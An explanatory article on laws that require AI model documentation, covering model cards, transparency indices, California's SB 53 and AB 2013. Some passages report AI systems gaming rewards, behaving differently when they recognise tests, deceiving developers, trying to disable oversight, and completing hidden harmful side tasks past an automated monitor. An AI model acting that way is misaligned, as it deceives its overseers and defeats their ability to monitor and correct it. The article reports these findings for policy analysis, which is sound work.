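# Laws That Require Model Documentation Before an AI Model Is Released

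## What model documentation is and how a law can require it before release

Model documentation is written information about an AI model's purpose, training data, test performance, risks and typical failures. AI developers have published it for years, mostly voluntarily, in documents usually called "model cards" or "system cards". California, New York, Illinois, the European Union, China and South Korea have now adopted rules that require some developers to document a model, usually before or when they offer it. Such rules are still the exception. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that governments initiated at the first AI safety summit in 2023, found that most efforts to manage AI risk remained voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legal duties.

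### What a card contains and who reads it

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record called a model card. They presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, so the model card is usually dated to then. They complained that people learned of a model's weak points only after it was in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and others then showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues argued that other industries did better. Makers of electronic components supply datasheets, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require clinical trial results broken down by age, race and gender.

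The template has nine sections. "Model details" covers the developer, date, version and type of model. "Intended use" names the tasks and users the developer intended, along with uses it considers out of scope. "Factors" lists what performance may vary with, such as groups of people, instruments and environments. Sections on metrics, evaluation data and training data explain how the developer measured performance and what data it used. "Quantitative analyses" gives the results for each group and for combinations of groups, so that a face detector's score for dark-skinned women appears separately from its score for women in general. The last two sections cover ethical considerations and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that developers might be unable to provide details of the training data, and did not expect them to reveal proprietary training techniques.

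*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) gave two worked examples, a detector of smiles and a detector of toxic comments, each built for a single task. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) applies the format to a general-purpose model. It describes the inputs (text, images, audio and video), the architecture, the hardware and, in two sentences, the training data. A long table compares the model with competitors on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The entry for intended use consists of four phrases: enhanced reasoning, advanced coding, multimodal understanding and long context. The card does not report results for different groups of people, which were central to the 2019 design.

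A system card also covers the safeguards around the model, such as filters on what users may ask, and tends to be much longer. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents of five leading developers. OpenAI's GPT-5 documents had the most extensive safety sections, which described attacks on the model by several outside organisations ("red-teaming") and tests for biological risk, cyber risk and deception. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 documents described the system as a whole in the most detail, including investigations of whether the model cheats to obtain rewards in training.

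Customers read these documents to decide whether a model suits their product, researchers use them to repeat or challenge the tests, and regulators use them to see whether a developer looked for the dangers that worry regulators. Mitchell and colleagues also hoped that people harmed by a model's decisions could use the card to seek a remedy. But *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays a concern that cards serve practitioners and regulators more than the people whom a model's outputs affect. Lawmakers who want to require documentation therefore first have to decide whom it is for.

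### Four ways to require documentation

The least demanding laws require only that the developer publish the document on its website when it releases the model, as California's SB 53 does for the largest models. No official reads it first. If the document is missing, anyone can see that and the state can go to court, but by then the model is already in use, and it normally stays in use. If the document is published but poor, what can be done depends largely on how precisely the statute lists the required contents. When the list is vague, critics can do little except publicize the problem. A ban on false statements gives the state more grounds to act, provided it can find out what the developer knew.

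A law can instead require developers to give the documentation to customers who build on the model, such as a software firm that puts a language model in a tool for hospitals. The EU's AI Act includes such a duty. These customers have a reason to read the documentation closely because they are responsible for their own products. If it is missing or lacks detail, they can refuse to buy, rely on their contract or complain to an authority. A small firm that depends on one large supplier will find all three difficult, and the public may never learn about the problem.

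Filing with a regulator gives the document to a body with legal powers while keeping it from competitors. If the law requires filing before release, a developer that releases a model without filing breaks the law from the first day, and the regulator can order it to withdraw the model. A missing file can go unnoticed for years under a rule that only requires the developer to keep the file ready and provide it on request. When a file is poor, the regulator asks questions and demands corrections, usually while the model remains available.

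Approval, which is also used for medicines, is the strictest arrangement. The developer submits the documentation and cannot lawfully release the model until the regulator approves it. The regulator may return a poor submission or refuse approval. This is the only one of the four arrangements in which release depends on the quality of the documentation. It also requires the most from the state, which needs staff who can judge the tests and must accept part of the blame when an approved model does harm. China's filing procedure for public chatbots is close to an approval system in practice.

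### The hook: how a government reaches a developer

A duty can bind a developer only if some fact connects the developer to the government that imposes it. Lawyers call this fact a jurisdictional hook, and three are available.

A government can regulate companies that are based or have staff on its territory. Such a rule is easy to enforce because the government's courts have power over the companies' officers, offices and bank accounts. But the rule doesn't cover foreign developers whose models its citizens use, and a company can move abroad to avoid it.

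Second, a law can apply to anyone who offers a model to people in the territory, wherever the company is based. The AI Act's duties, for example, begin with "placing on the market", the first time a developer makes a model available in the Union. This gives a government with a large market influence over foreign companies, but a developer can avoid the law by keeping its model out of that market, and a fine may be hard to collect from a company without local assets.

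A government can also use its position as a customer and refuse to buy models that come without documentation. It can do this through its own purchasing rules, without any power over the industry. The penalty is a lost contract, which matters to a company with large government sales but very little to one that sells to consumers.

### Training compute as a threshold

Lawmakers generally want to spare small developers, and several laws separate large models from small ones by training compute: the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train the model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. For a standard language model a rule of thumb gives the total:

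C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that make up the model, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. The factor of 6 comes from the roughly two operations per parameter needed to process each token and the roughly four more needed to calculate how to adjust that parameter during training. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data thus needs about 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That is slightly above the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 and well above the 10^25 at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only the parameters used.

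A training-compute threshold appeals to lawmakers because developers can calculate the figure before training starts, so they know in advance whether the law will apply. Compute also tracks cost, which keeps university groups and most start-ups below the threshold. But compute is only a crude measure of danger. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training, including using extra computing power while the model works out an answer. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold, but no threshold based on training compute includes the computation used to produce each answer.

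Outsiders also have trouble checking training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which is part of an annual scoring of what AI companies disclose, lists it among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. AI21 Labs, one of the more open developers, reported 6 × 10^23 operations in 2024, about 1/170 of California's threshold, but gave no figure in 2025.

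### The record of voluntary documentation

The usual argument for a mandate is that developers promised to document their models and then did so late, thinly or not at all. The best-known case is Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a pledge to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. Google announced the model's experimental version on 25 March 2025 (Kavukcuoglu, 2025, *Gemini 2.5*). A spokesperson said on 2 April that documentation was "forthcoming", but a week later Fortune (2025) still could not find a model card. The card is dated 16 April, 22 days after the announcement. A longer version followed, which Google DeepMind's own list, *Model cards*, dates to 27 June 2025.

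In the six-page card, Google says it tested the model under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, but gives no results from those tests. It reports other safety results only as changes from an older model. For example, violations in text fell by 3.6 percentage points, but the card doesn't include the starting level. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the card "meager". According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), he suspected that Google either had not finished its safety testing before the release or was holding the results back until all users had the model, but nobody outside the company could tell which.

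Google denied that it had broken its word. It called the model a "preview" and had planned to publish the full technical report at the general release. Sixty British lawmakers disagreed in an open letter that August (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Among other things, they asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can first use a model. The pledge had left this open to dispute, which a statute can prevent by defining the term. OpenAI also published the system card for its Deep Research product weeks late, and it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

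Establishing a pattern requires a systematic count rather than a handful of embarrassing releases. For the 2025 edition of their index, the latest, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 against 100 indicators: 34 on the resources used to build a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use afterwards. Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, the team collected public information, using AI agents to help with the search and having people review every item found. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported results, which can make a model look better than it is.

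The average had been 58 in 2024, but part of the decline reflects stricter marking. Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, explains that the team added indicators in 2025 and raised the bar for several old ones. Companies that prepared their own reports also scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures willingness to cooperate with it. The changes at individual companies are harder to attribute to the index's methods. Meta fell from 60 to 31, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) links the fall to real changes in practice, including the lack of a technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4.

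Mamirov and colleagues took a different approach in their Atlas, scoring the documentation of 50 models out of 100 points, with 45 points for safety evaluations and critical risks. Software searched the web for the documentation, and three language models graded each item as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, with the majority deciding. This cost under $3. Leading developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored about 80 percent, and most providers scored below 60 percent. The models lost the most points on deceptive behaviour, which is worth 4 points per model; together they lost 148 of a possible 200. The paper is rough in places (the text gives 23 scored items, but the scheme lists 36), and grades from language models need more checking than grades from people.

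xAI thus stands near the top of one ranking and at the bottom of the other. Some of the gap may come from timing, since the Atlas looked at documents for Grok 4.1, a late-2025 model. Most of the rest probably comes from the questions. The index asks about data, computing power, labour and use, where xAI discloses next to nothing, while the Atlas rewards pages on refusals and resistance to attack, which xAI does publish. Either way a high score shows that a company has written about a subject. Neither study tested whether what it wrote was true.

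The companies show little sign of correcting this unprompted. Liang and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that having a card affected downloads only moderately. Wan and colleagues suspect that the large developers want to avoid a very low rank and gain little from a high one. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, gave no company more than a C+ for safety. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. A company can't revise a statute when it becomes inconvenient, as it can a voluntary promise.

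### Objections to a mandate

Cost is the most common objection. Mamirov and colleagues, who favour more disclosure, concede that thorough documentation takes dedicated teams to test safety, trace data and keep up with new versions. The objection is unconvincing for a developer with billions in revenue. It is stronger for small firms, but there is some reason to doubt it even there, because Writer and AI21 Labs, both far smaller than Google or Meta, had the best scores in the index after IBM. Both sell mainly to businesses, which may well ask for the information anyway.

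A better objection is that documentation can reveal trade secrets. Details of data, architecture and training methods can help a competitor, and a list of data sources can also help a plaintiff. Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. The strength of this objection depends on which of the four arrangements a law uses, because a confidential filing protects secrets that publication would expose. But a confidential filing also prevents outside researchers from checking the developer's claims, so the regulator has to do all the checking.

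The third worry is that developers will write whatever satisfies the form. Voluntary cards already give grounds for this. The "Known Limitations" section of the Gemini card lists hallucinations and weaknesses in causal understanding and complex deduction, which nearly every language model on the market in 2025 shared. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew up 43 requirements from ethics guidelines and documentation frameworks and compared them with ten cards. All ten explained the quality of the data, the training or the results, but none described measures against outside attack or for the privacy of people in the training data. The sample is small, but five of the cards came from a list that earlier studies had singled out for praise.

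A mandate could fill such gaps on paper by requiring a heading for each subject, but it would not make the text under those headings accurate. According to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), Mitchell and colleagues recognised from the start that a card is only as reliable as the person who writes it. Even an honest developer can now file a misleading result, because models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues, who report this change, warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

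## California's SB 53: a published report with every frontier model

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Developers must publish a report on their websites before or when they release a frontier model. The largest developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had tried to pass a much stricter one a year earlier.

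### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that legislators received shortly before the final vote on SB 53, describes the earlier bill. A developer would have had to adopt safety protocols before training began, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, and hire an outside auditor. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new state board would have issued guidance and decided which models to cover as the technology changed. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the developer would have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offence.

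Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, in September 2024. He thought cost and size were the wrong basis for regulation, because small specialized models might be just as dangerous and rules on large ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks. But he rejected waiting for Congress or a catastrophe before California acted, and he asked three scholars to lead a study of what the state should do.

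The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill. Its motto was "trust but verify". Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so the state should have them publish what they know and make sure that others can check it. The report argued that publication was better than a private filing for most purposes, because journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to notice harm. Publication would also cost little, since companies already produce much of the information for their own use. The report cautioned that, under the First Amendment, a duty to disclose is more likely to survive in court if the information is factual and uncontroversial.

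For the "verify" half of the motto, Bommasani and colleagues wanted more than publication. They recommended assessments by independent third parties and legal protection for outside researchers, whose work companies' terms of service often forbid. They also wanted developers to disclose how they obtain training data and how people use their models after release. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, accurately describes SB 53 as adopting "key elements" of the expert report, but the law requires none of these measures. A separate California law, AB 2013, already dealt with training data.

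Earlier versions of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030. Wiener dropped the audits to meet objections, though California has since returned to the idea. He also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million. He removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, as well as whistleblower protection for contractors. Earlier drafts would have published assessments of the risk from models that a company uses internally, but the final bill made them confidential. The committee called the remaining bill "very light-touch". LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records the Senate's final vote on 13 September as 29 to 8, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

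The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Labour unions, the University of California and many AI safety organisations supported it, as did Anthropic, the only major frontier developer the committee listed as a supporter. In its letter, Anthropic argued that without a law, competition would give developers growing reasons to cut back on safety and disclosure. The company had an interest in the bill, since it already published most of what the bill required and the law would make its rivals do the same. Its argument is still a good one, because several developers later weakened their voluntary commitments.

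The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless it was amended further. Their main complaint was that the bill singled out developers by size rather than by the risk of each model. They pointed to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a highly capable model. The governor's own experts had also cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. The objection has force, because a start-up with billions from investors but no product to bring in revenue can train a frontier model. The associations also considered a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes, but the final text includes no such grace period.

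### Which models and developers the law covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute as enacted. The statute defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a big company cannot avoid this category by placing its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

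Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters on 3 × 10^13 tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

which is 72 percent of the threshold. If the company stops there and has no other large model, SB 53 does not apply to it. Now suppose it adds a long period of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, and this takes another 4 × 10^25 operations:

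7.2 × 10^25 + 4 × 10^25 = 1.12 × 10^26 operations

The model is now a frontier model. The company may already have been a frontier developer for months, because the definition includes anyone who has begun training a model and "intends to use" that much computing power.

The statute has no rules for counting training operations, so two developers with identical models near the threshold could arrive at different totals. For example, a model generates vast numbers of attempted answers during reinforcement learning, and one developer might count the operations spent generating them while another counts only those spent adjusting the parameters. It is also unclear whether a company that further trains somebody else's open-weight model must include the original training run in its total. If so, a small firm could have a frontier model under the statute after a few days' work. The business associations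 asked the legislature to clarify this, but the final text doesn't settle it.

The definitions also do not mention California. As written, they cover a developer anywhere in the world, though a court would presumably require some connection with the state, such as an office or customers there.

Newsom had complained that SB 1047 could not keep pace with the technology. To address this, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Its recommendations take effect only if the legislature passes them.

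One more definition limits almost everything that the law requires developers to disclose about safety. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
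- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can readily find elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The requirement that the harm come from a single incident matters far more in practice. If a model gave dangerous medical advice to ten thousand people, one at a time, the resulting deaths would probably fall outside the definition, regardless of their number. Unequal error rates between groups of people, which model cards were originally meant to expose, would probably fall outside it too.

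### What the transparency report contains

A developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This definition largely settles disputes like the one over Google's "preview" of Gemini 2.5 Pro, because a model the public can use should count as deployed whatever the release is called. Giving a model to third parties primarily so they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so outside testers can work on it before the report is published. A company might try to describe a broad preview as an evaluation, and a court would then have to decide the preview's primary purpose. Even a very powerful model needs no transparency report if only the developer's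 own staff use it, because it has not been deployed.

Every frontier developer must publish seven items of basic information, and large frontier developers must also publish four summaries about catastrophic risk. Developers can include this material in a longer document, such as a model card or system card, and the statute sets no length or format. The committee noted that existing model cards varied so much in detail that some models could look safer than others merely because of how their developers had written about them. SB 53 specifies the topics developers must cover but does little else to make the cards comparable.

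Anthropic (2026) condenses its system cards into summaries on a website called the Transparency Hub. The table below compares the statute's list with the summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026.

| What SB 53 requires | Summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|
| **Every frontier developer** | |
| Developer's website | The summary appears on Anthropic's own site |
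| A way for a person to contact the developer | No entry |
| Release date | "September 2026", without the day |
| Languages supported | No entry |
| Types of output | Text, including text-based artifacts, and diagrams |
| Intended uses | Well-defined everyday tasks, fixing bugs, and making documents, slides and spreadsheets |
| General restrictions on use | A reference to the company's Usage Policy |
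| **Large frontier developers only** | |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Tests concerning chemical and biological weapons, autonomous AI research, and harmful behaviour that Anthropic did not intend |
| Results of those assessments | Anthropic treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons; it finds that the model does not reach the higher thresholds, and rates the risk from unintended behaviour as low |
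| Extent of third-party involvement | No entry for these assessments |
| Other steps taken under the framework | Automated filters that block attempts to get help with such weapons |

The company can meet its duty through the full system card, to which the summary refers readers for the complete results, so the blank entries don't show a breach. The comparison does show that the first seven items are of little use to anyone worried about danger. They are very short and, unlike the template that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018, leave out the training data, the tests and the results.

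The four summaries are more useful, but the statute doesn't specify how much detail they need. Anthropic reached several of its conclusions about Sonnet 5.5 by comparing it with Claude Opus 5.5. It had found that Opus 5.5 did not cross its higher thresholds for biological weapons or autonomy, and it concluded the same about Sonnet 5.5 because that model was less capable on most tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, similarly refers to an earlier assessment of Claude Fable 5. This is a sensible way to save work, but a reader who wants the evidence for one model may have to find it in the documents for another.

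Numbers are also scarce where they would help most. Anthropic tested whether Sonnet 5.5 could carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job without an automated monitor catching it. The model almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning. When its reasoning was hidden, it succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 5 and less often than Opus 5.5, but the summary gives no figures for either setting. Anthropic did give a figure for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, which succeeded 6 percent of the time on one test with hidden reasoning, compared with 49 percent for Opus 5.5. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar weakness. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize "the results", but it is unclear whether a comparison without figures is enough.

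The Sonnet 5.5 summary also contains no results on cyberattacks, radiological threats or nuclear threats. Anthropic's own framework covers all three, and the legal definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks. The summary does disclose an unflattering change in Anthropic's risk assessment. In August 2026, the company raised its estimate of the risk from unintended behaviour from "very low" to "low", after incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain.

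A report can also change after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 opens with a log of corrections made during February. Most are trivial, such as changing a test score from 70.7 to 70.6 percent. One narrowed the description of a commitment from "all future models" above a certain level of capability to "all future frontier models", which was, according to the log, the company's original wording. SB 53 has no rule on such edits, so Anthropic's public log was voluntary, and another developer could replace the file without telling anyone.

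### The framework behind the report

The four summaries refer to a second document, the frontier AI framework, which only large frontier developers need. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces the provision. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that explains its approach to ten topics:

1. using national and international standards and accepted industry practice;
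2. setting and testing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. reducing the risks that these tests reveal;
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively within the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models against theft or tampering;
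8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff follow these processes;
10. managing the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around the company's oversight.

The developer has to describe its approach to each topic, but the approach need not be good. For example, it could presumably write that it does not use third parties. The legislature relied on embarrassment to discourage weak approaches. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that companies that do not build up their processes will have to report publicly how they fall short.

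SB 53 makes the framework legally binding by requiring large developers to "comply with" it. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety policy risked bad publicity. Now a large developer that does so breaks California law, and within months critics accused OpenAI of doing this with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. But the duty also gives developers a reason to promise less, because breaches of precise commitments are easier to prove. A company can avoid a breach by writing only that it will "consider" or "take into account" a risk.

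A developer can also change the framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material modification within 30 days, with a justification. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification". The law also does not prohibit changes that weaken the framework, so a developer can still abandon its commitments publicly. Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not do so "quietly".

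Anthropic and OpenAI have both separated their legally enforceable documents from their earlier policies. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published a new Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and similar laws and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, which may go beyond what the law requires. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that applies relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework, which still covers practices that exceed legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

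This is a reasonable way for a lawyer to limit a client's liability, and it may encourage companies to keep more ambitious policies than they would if every sentence could lead to a penalty. But the strictest promises may then be in the document that SB 53 does not require companies to follow. The two documents are also easy to confuse. The Sonnet 5.5 summary describes the tests as evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy, whereas the statute requires a summary of assessments under the compliance framework. The two policies overlap so much that the difference may be only in name.

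### False statements and redactions

Voluntary policies are still partly within the law's reach, because SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A large frontier developer also may not misstate its compliance with its own framework. The ban covers statements outside the transparency report, so a false claim in a blog post or an interview could violate it.

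A late amendment exempted statements that the developer made in good faith, provided they were also reasonable under the circumstances. A company that sincerely believed a careless claim would therefore still be liable, at least in principle. But if a model recognized that it was being tested and behaved better than it otherwise would, and the developer had no reason to suspect this, the published result would be wrong but not unlawful. To prove a violation in a less innocent case, the Attorney General would need evidence of what the company's staff knew when they wrote the statement.

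Developers may black out parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The business associations wanted developers to be allowed to omit sensitive information without justifying it.

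In practice, they may have got much of what they wanted. The transparency report requires only summaries, and a company that writes a short summary has nothing to redact, so it has no omission to explain and, on a literal reading, no unredacted text to keep. SB 53 also lacks the power SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General to request the unredacted records, so the office would have to rely on its general investigative powers or a lawsuit.

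### What the state learns in confidence

Some of the most serious risks may arise before release, while a company uses a new model for its own research. Bommasani and colleagues described experiments in which models had deceived their developers or tried to disable oversight, and they noted that biosecurity regulation covers internal research whether or not anything reaches the public. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must every three months send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act.

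The office also receives reports of "critical safety incidents", and here the duty covers every frontier developer. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

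Only the last kind covers events that have not yet caused harm, and it excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first heading until someone was injured. Late amendments narrowed several categories to incidents that had caused actual harm.

A developer must report an incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The business associations complained that companies might not know all the facts after 15 days, but the statute lets a developer amend its report later, which addresses most of that concern. Members of the public can report incidents too. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual account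 of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. The office can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

Employees may be the ones who reveal that a published report is false. SB 53 protects staff who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop them from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person in the company about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or retaliate against them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, send monthly updates to each person who reports one, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

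An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way regardless. California's general whistleblower law already covered reports of illegal conduct, as opponents argued, but a company can create a grave danger without breaking any existing law, which is why Bommasani and colleagues had suggested broader protection. Removing contractors from the new protection left a significant gap, because it excludes the outside testers a developer hires to attack its model, who may know best whether the published summary is honest.

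### One model, two companies

A developer's duties depend heavily on its revenue. If the developer of the model in the earlier example, trained with 1.12 × 10^26 operations, had revenue of $300 million last year, it must publish the seven basic items, report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. It doesn't need a framework, and it can release the model without disclosing whether it tested for dangerous capabilities.

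If the developer took in $600 million, it must provide all of that plus the framework, the four summaries, the confidential reports on internal use and the anonymous channel for staff. The model and any danger it poses are the same in both cases. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that grows from $300 million in 2026 to $600 million in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

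Section 22757.15 penalizes only *large* frontier developers. It allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, when one fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, doesn't report an incident or departs from its own framework. If the company with $300 million in revenue publishes nothing, it breaks the law, but the section provides no fine. Another statute might provide one, because SB 53 leaves existing rights and remedies in place. For the company with $600 million, the maximum penalty per violation is about 0.17 percent of a year's revenue. It is unclear from the text whether a missing report is one violation or a new one each day, which could matter more than the cap.

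Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Customers, competitors and researchers who find a false statement in a report can publicize it or complain to the Attorney General's office.

Developers also have some control over when they must publish a report, because the statute requires a new one for a "substantially modified" model but doesn't define the phrase. Only large developers have to explain in their frameworks how they decide. Companies now update their models every few weeks, and a series of updates could produce a very different model even if no single change looked substantial. The Attorney General could challenge a company's judgement in court, but would first have to learn what had changed.

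No agency is responsible for reading or approving the published reports. SB 53 does not authorize officials to delay a release or order a developer to withdraw a model.

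## California's AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit over training-data summaries

SB 53 leaves training data to another California law, AB 2013, which Governor Newsom signed on 28 September 2024. Since 1 January 2026, anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system has had to post a summary of its training data. Three days before the law took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued to stop it. Sokhansanj points out in a commentary for the research institute LawAI that companies could use the same constitutional arguments against later transparency laws.

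### What developers must disclose

Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who wrote the bill, argued that people had valid doubts about AI products and no good way to resolve them. She argued that if they knew what data a product was trained on, they could compare it with others or allow for its weaknesses. *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, records her argument and those of supporters such as the California Labor Federation, which wanted workers to know what went into software that helps decide whom to hire.

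Business groups thought the bill was far too broad. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted to limit it to high-risk systems and complained that even simple statistical models might count as AI. The legislature partly met these objections. The June 2024 draft covered every kind of AI, while the final law covers only generative AI, which produces text, images, video or audio resembling its training data. Legislators also dropped a requirement to give sample values from the data. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, they replaced an earlier draft's "description of each dataset" with a "high-level summary". The firm reads this change as an admission that a developer's choice of datasets might itself be a trade secret.

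AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* reproduces the statute, which defines a developer as any person, company, or state or local agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for public use. The law has no threshold for training compute or revenue, so it covers far more companies than SB 53. For example, a two-person firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model and offers the result as a free chatbot must post a summary, although the words "data used by the developer" suggest that the firm can leave out the data used to train the original model.

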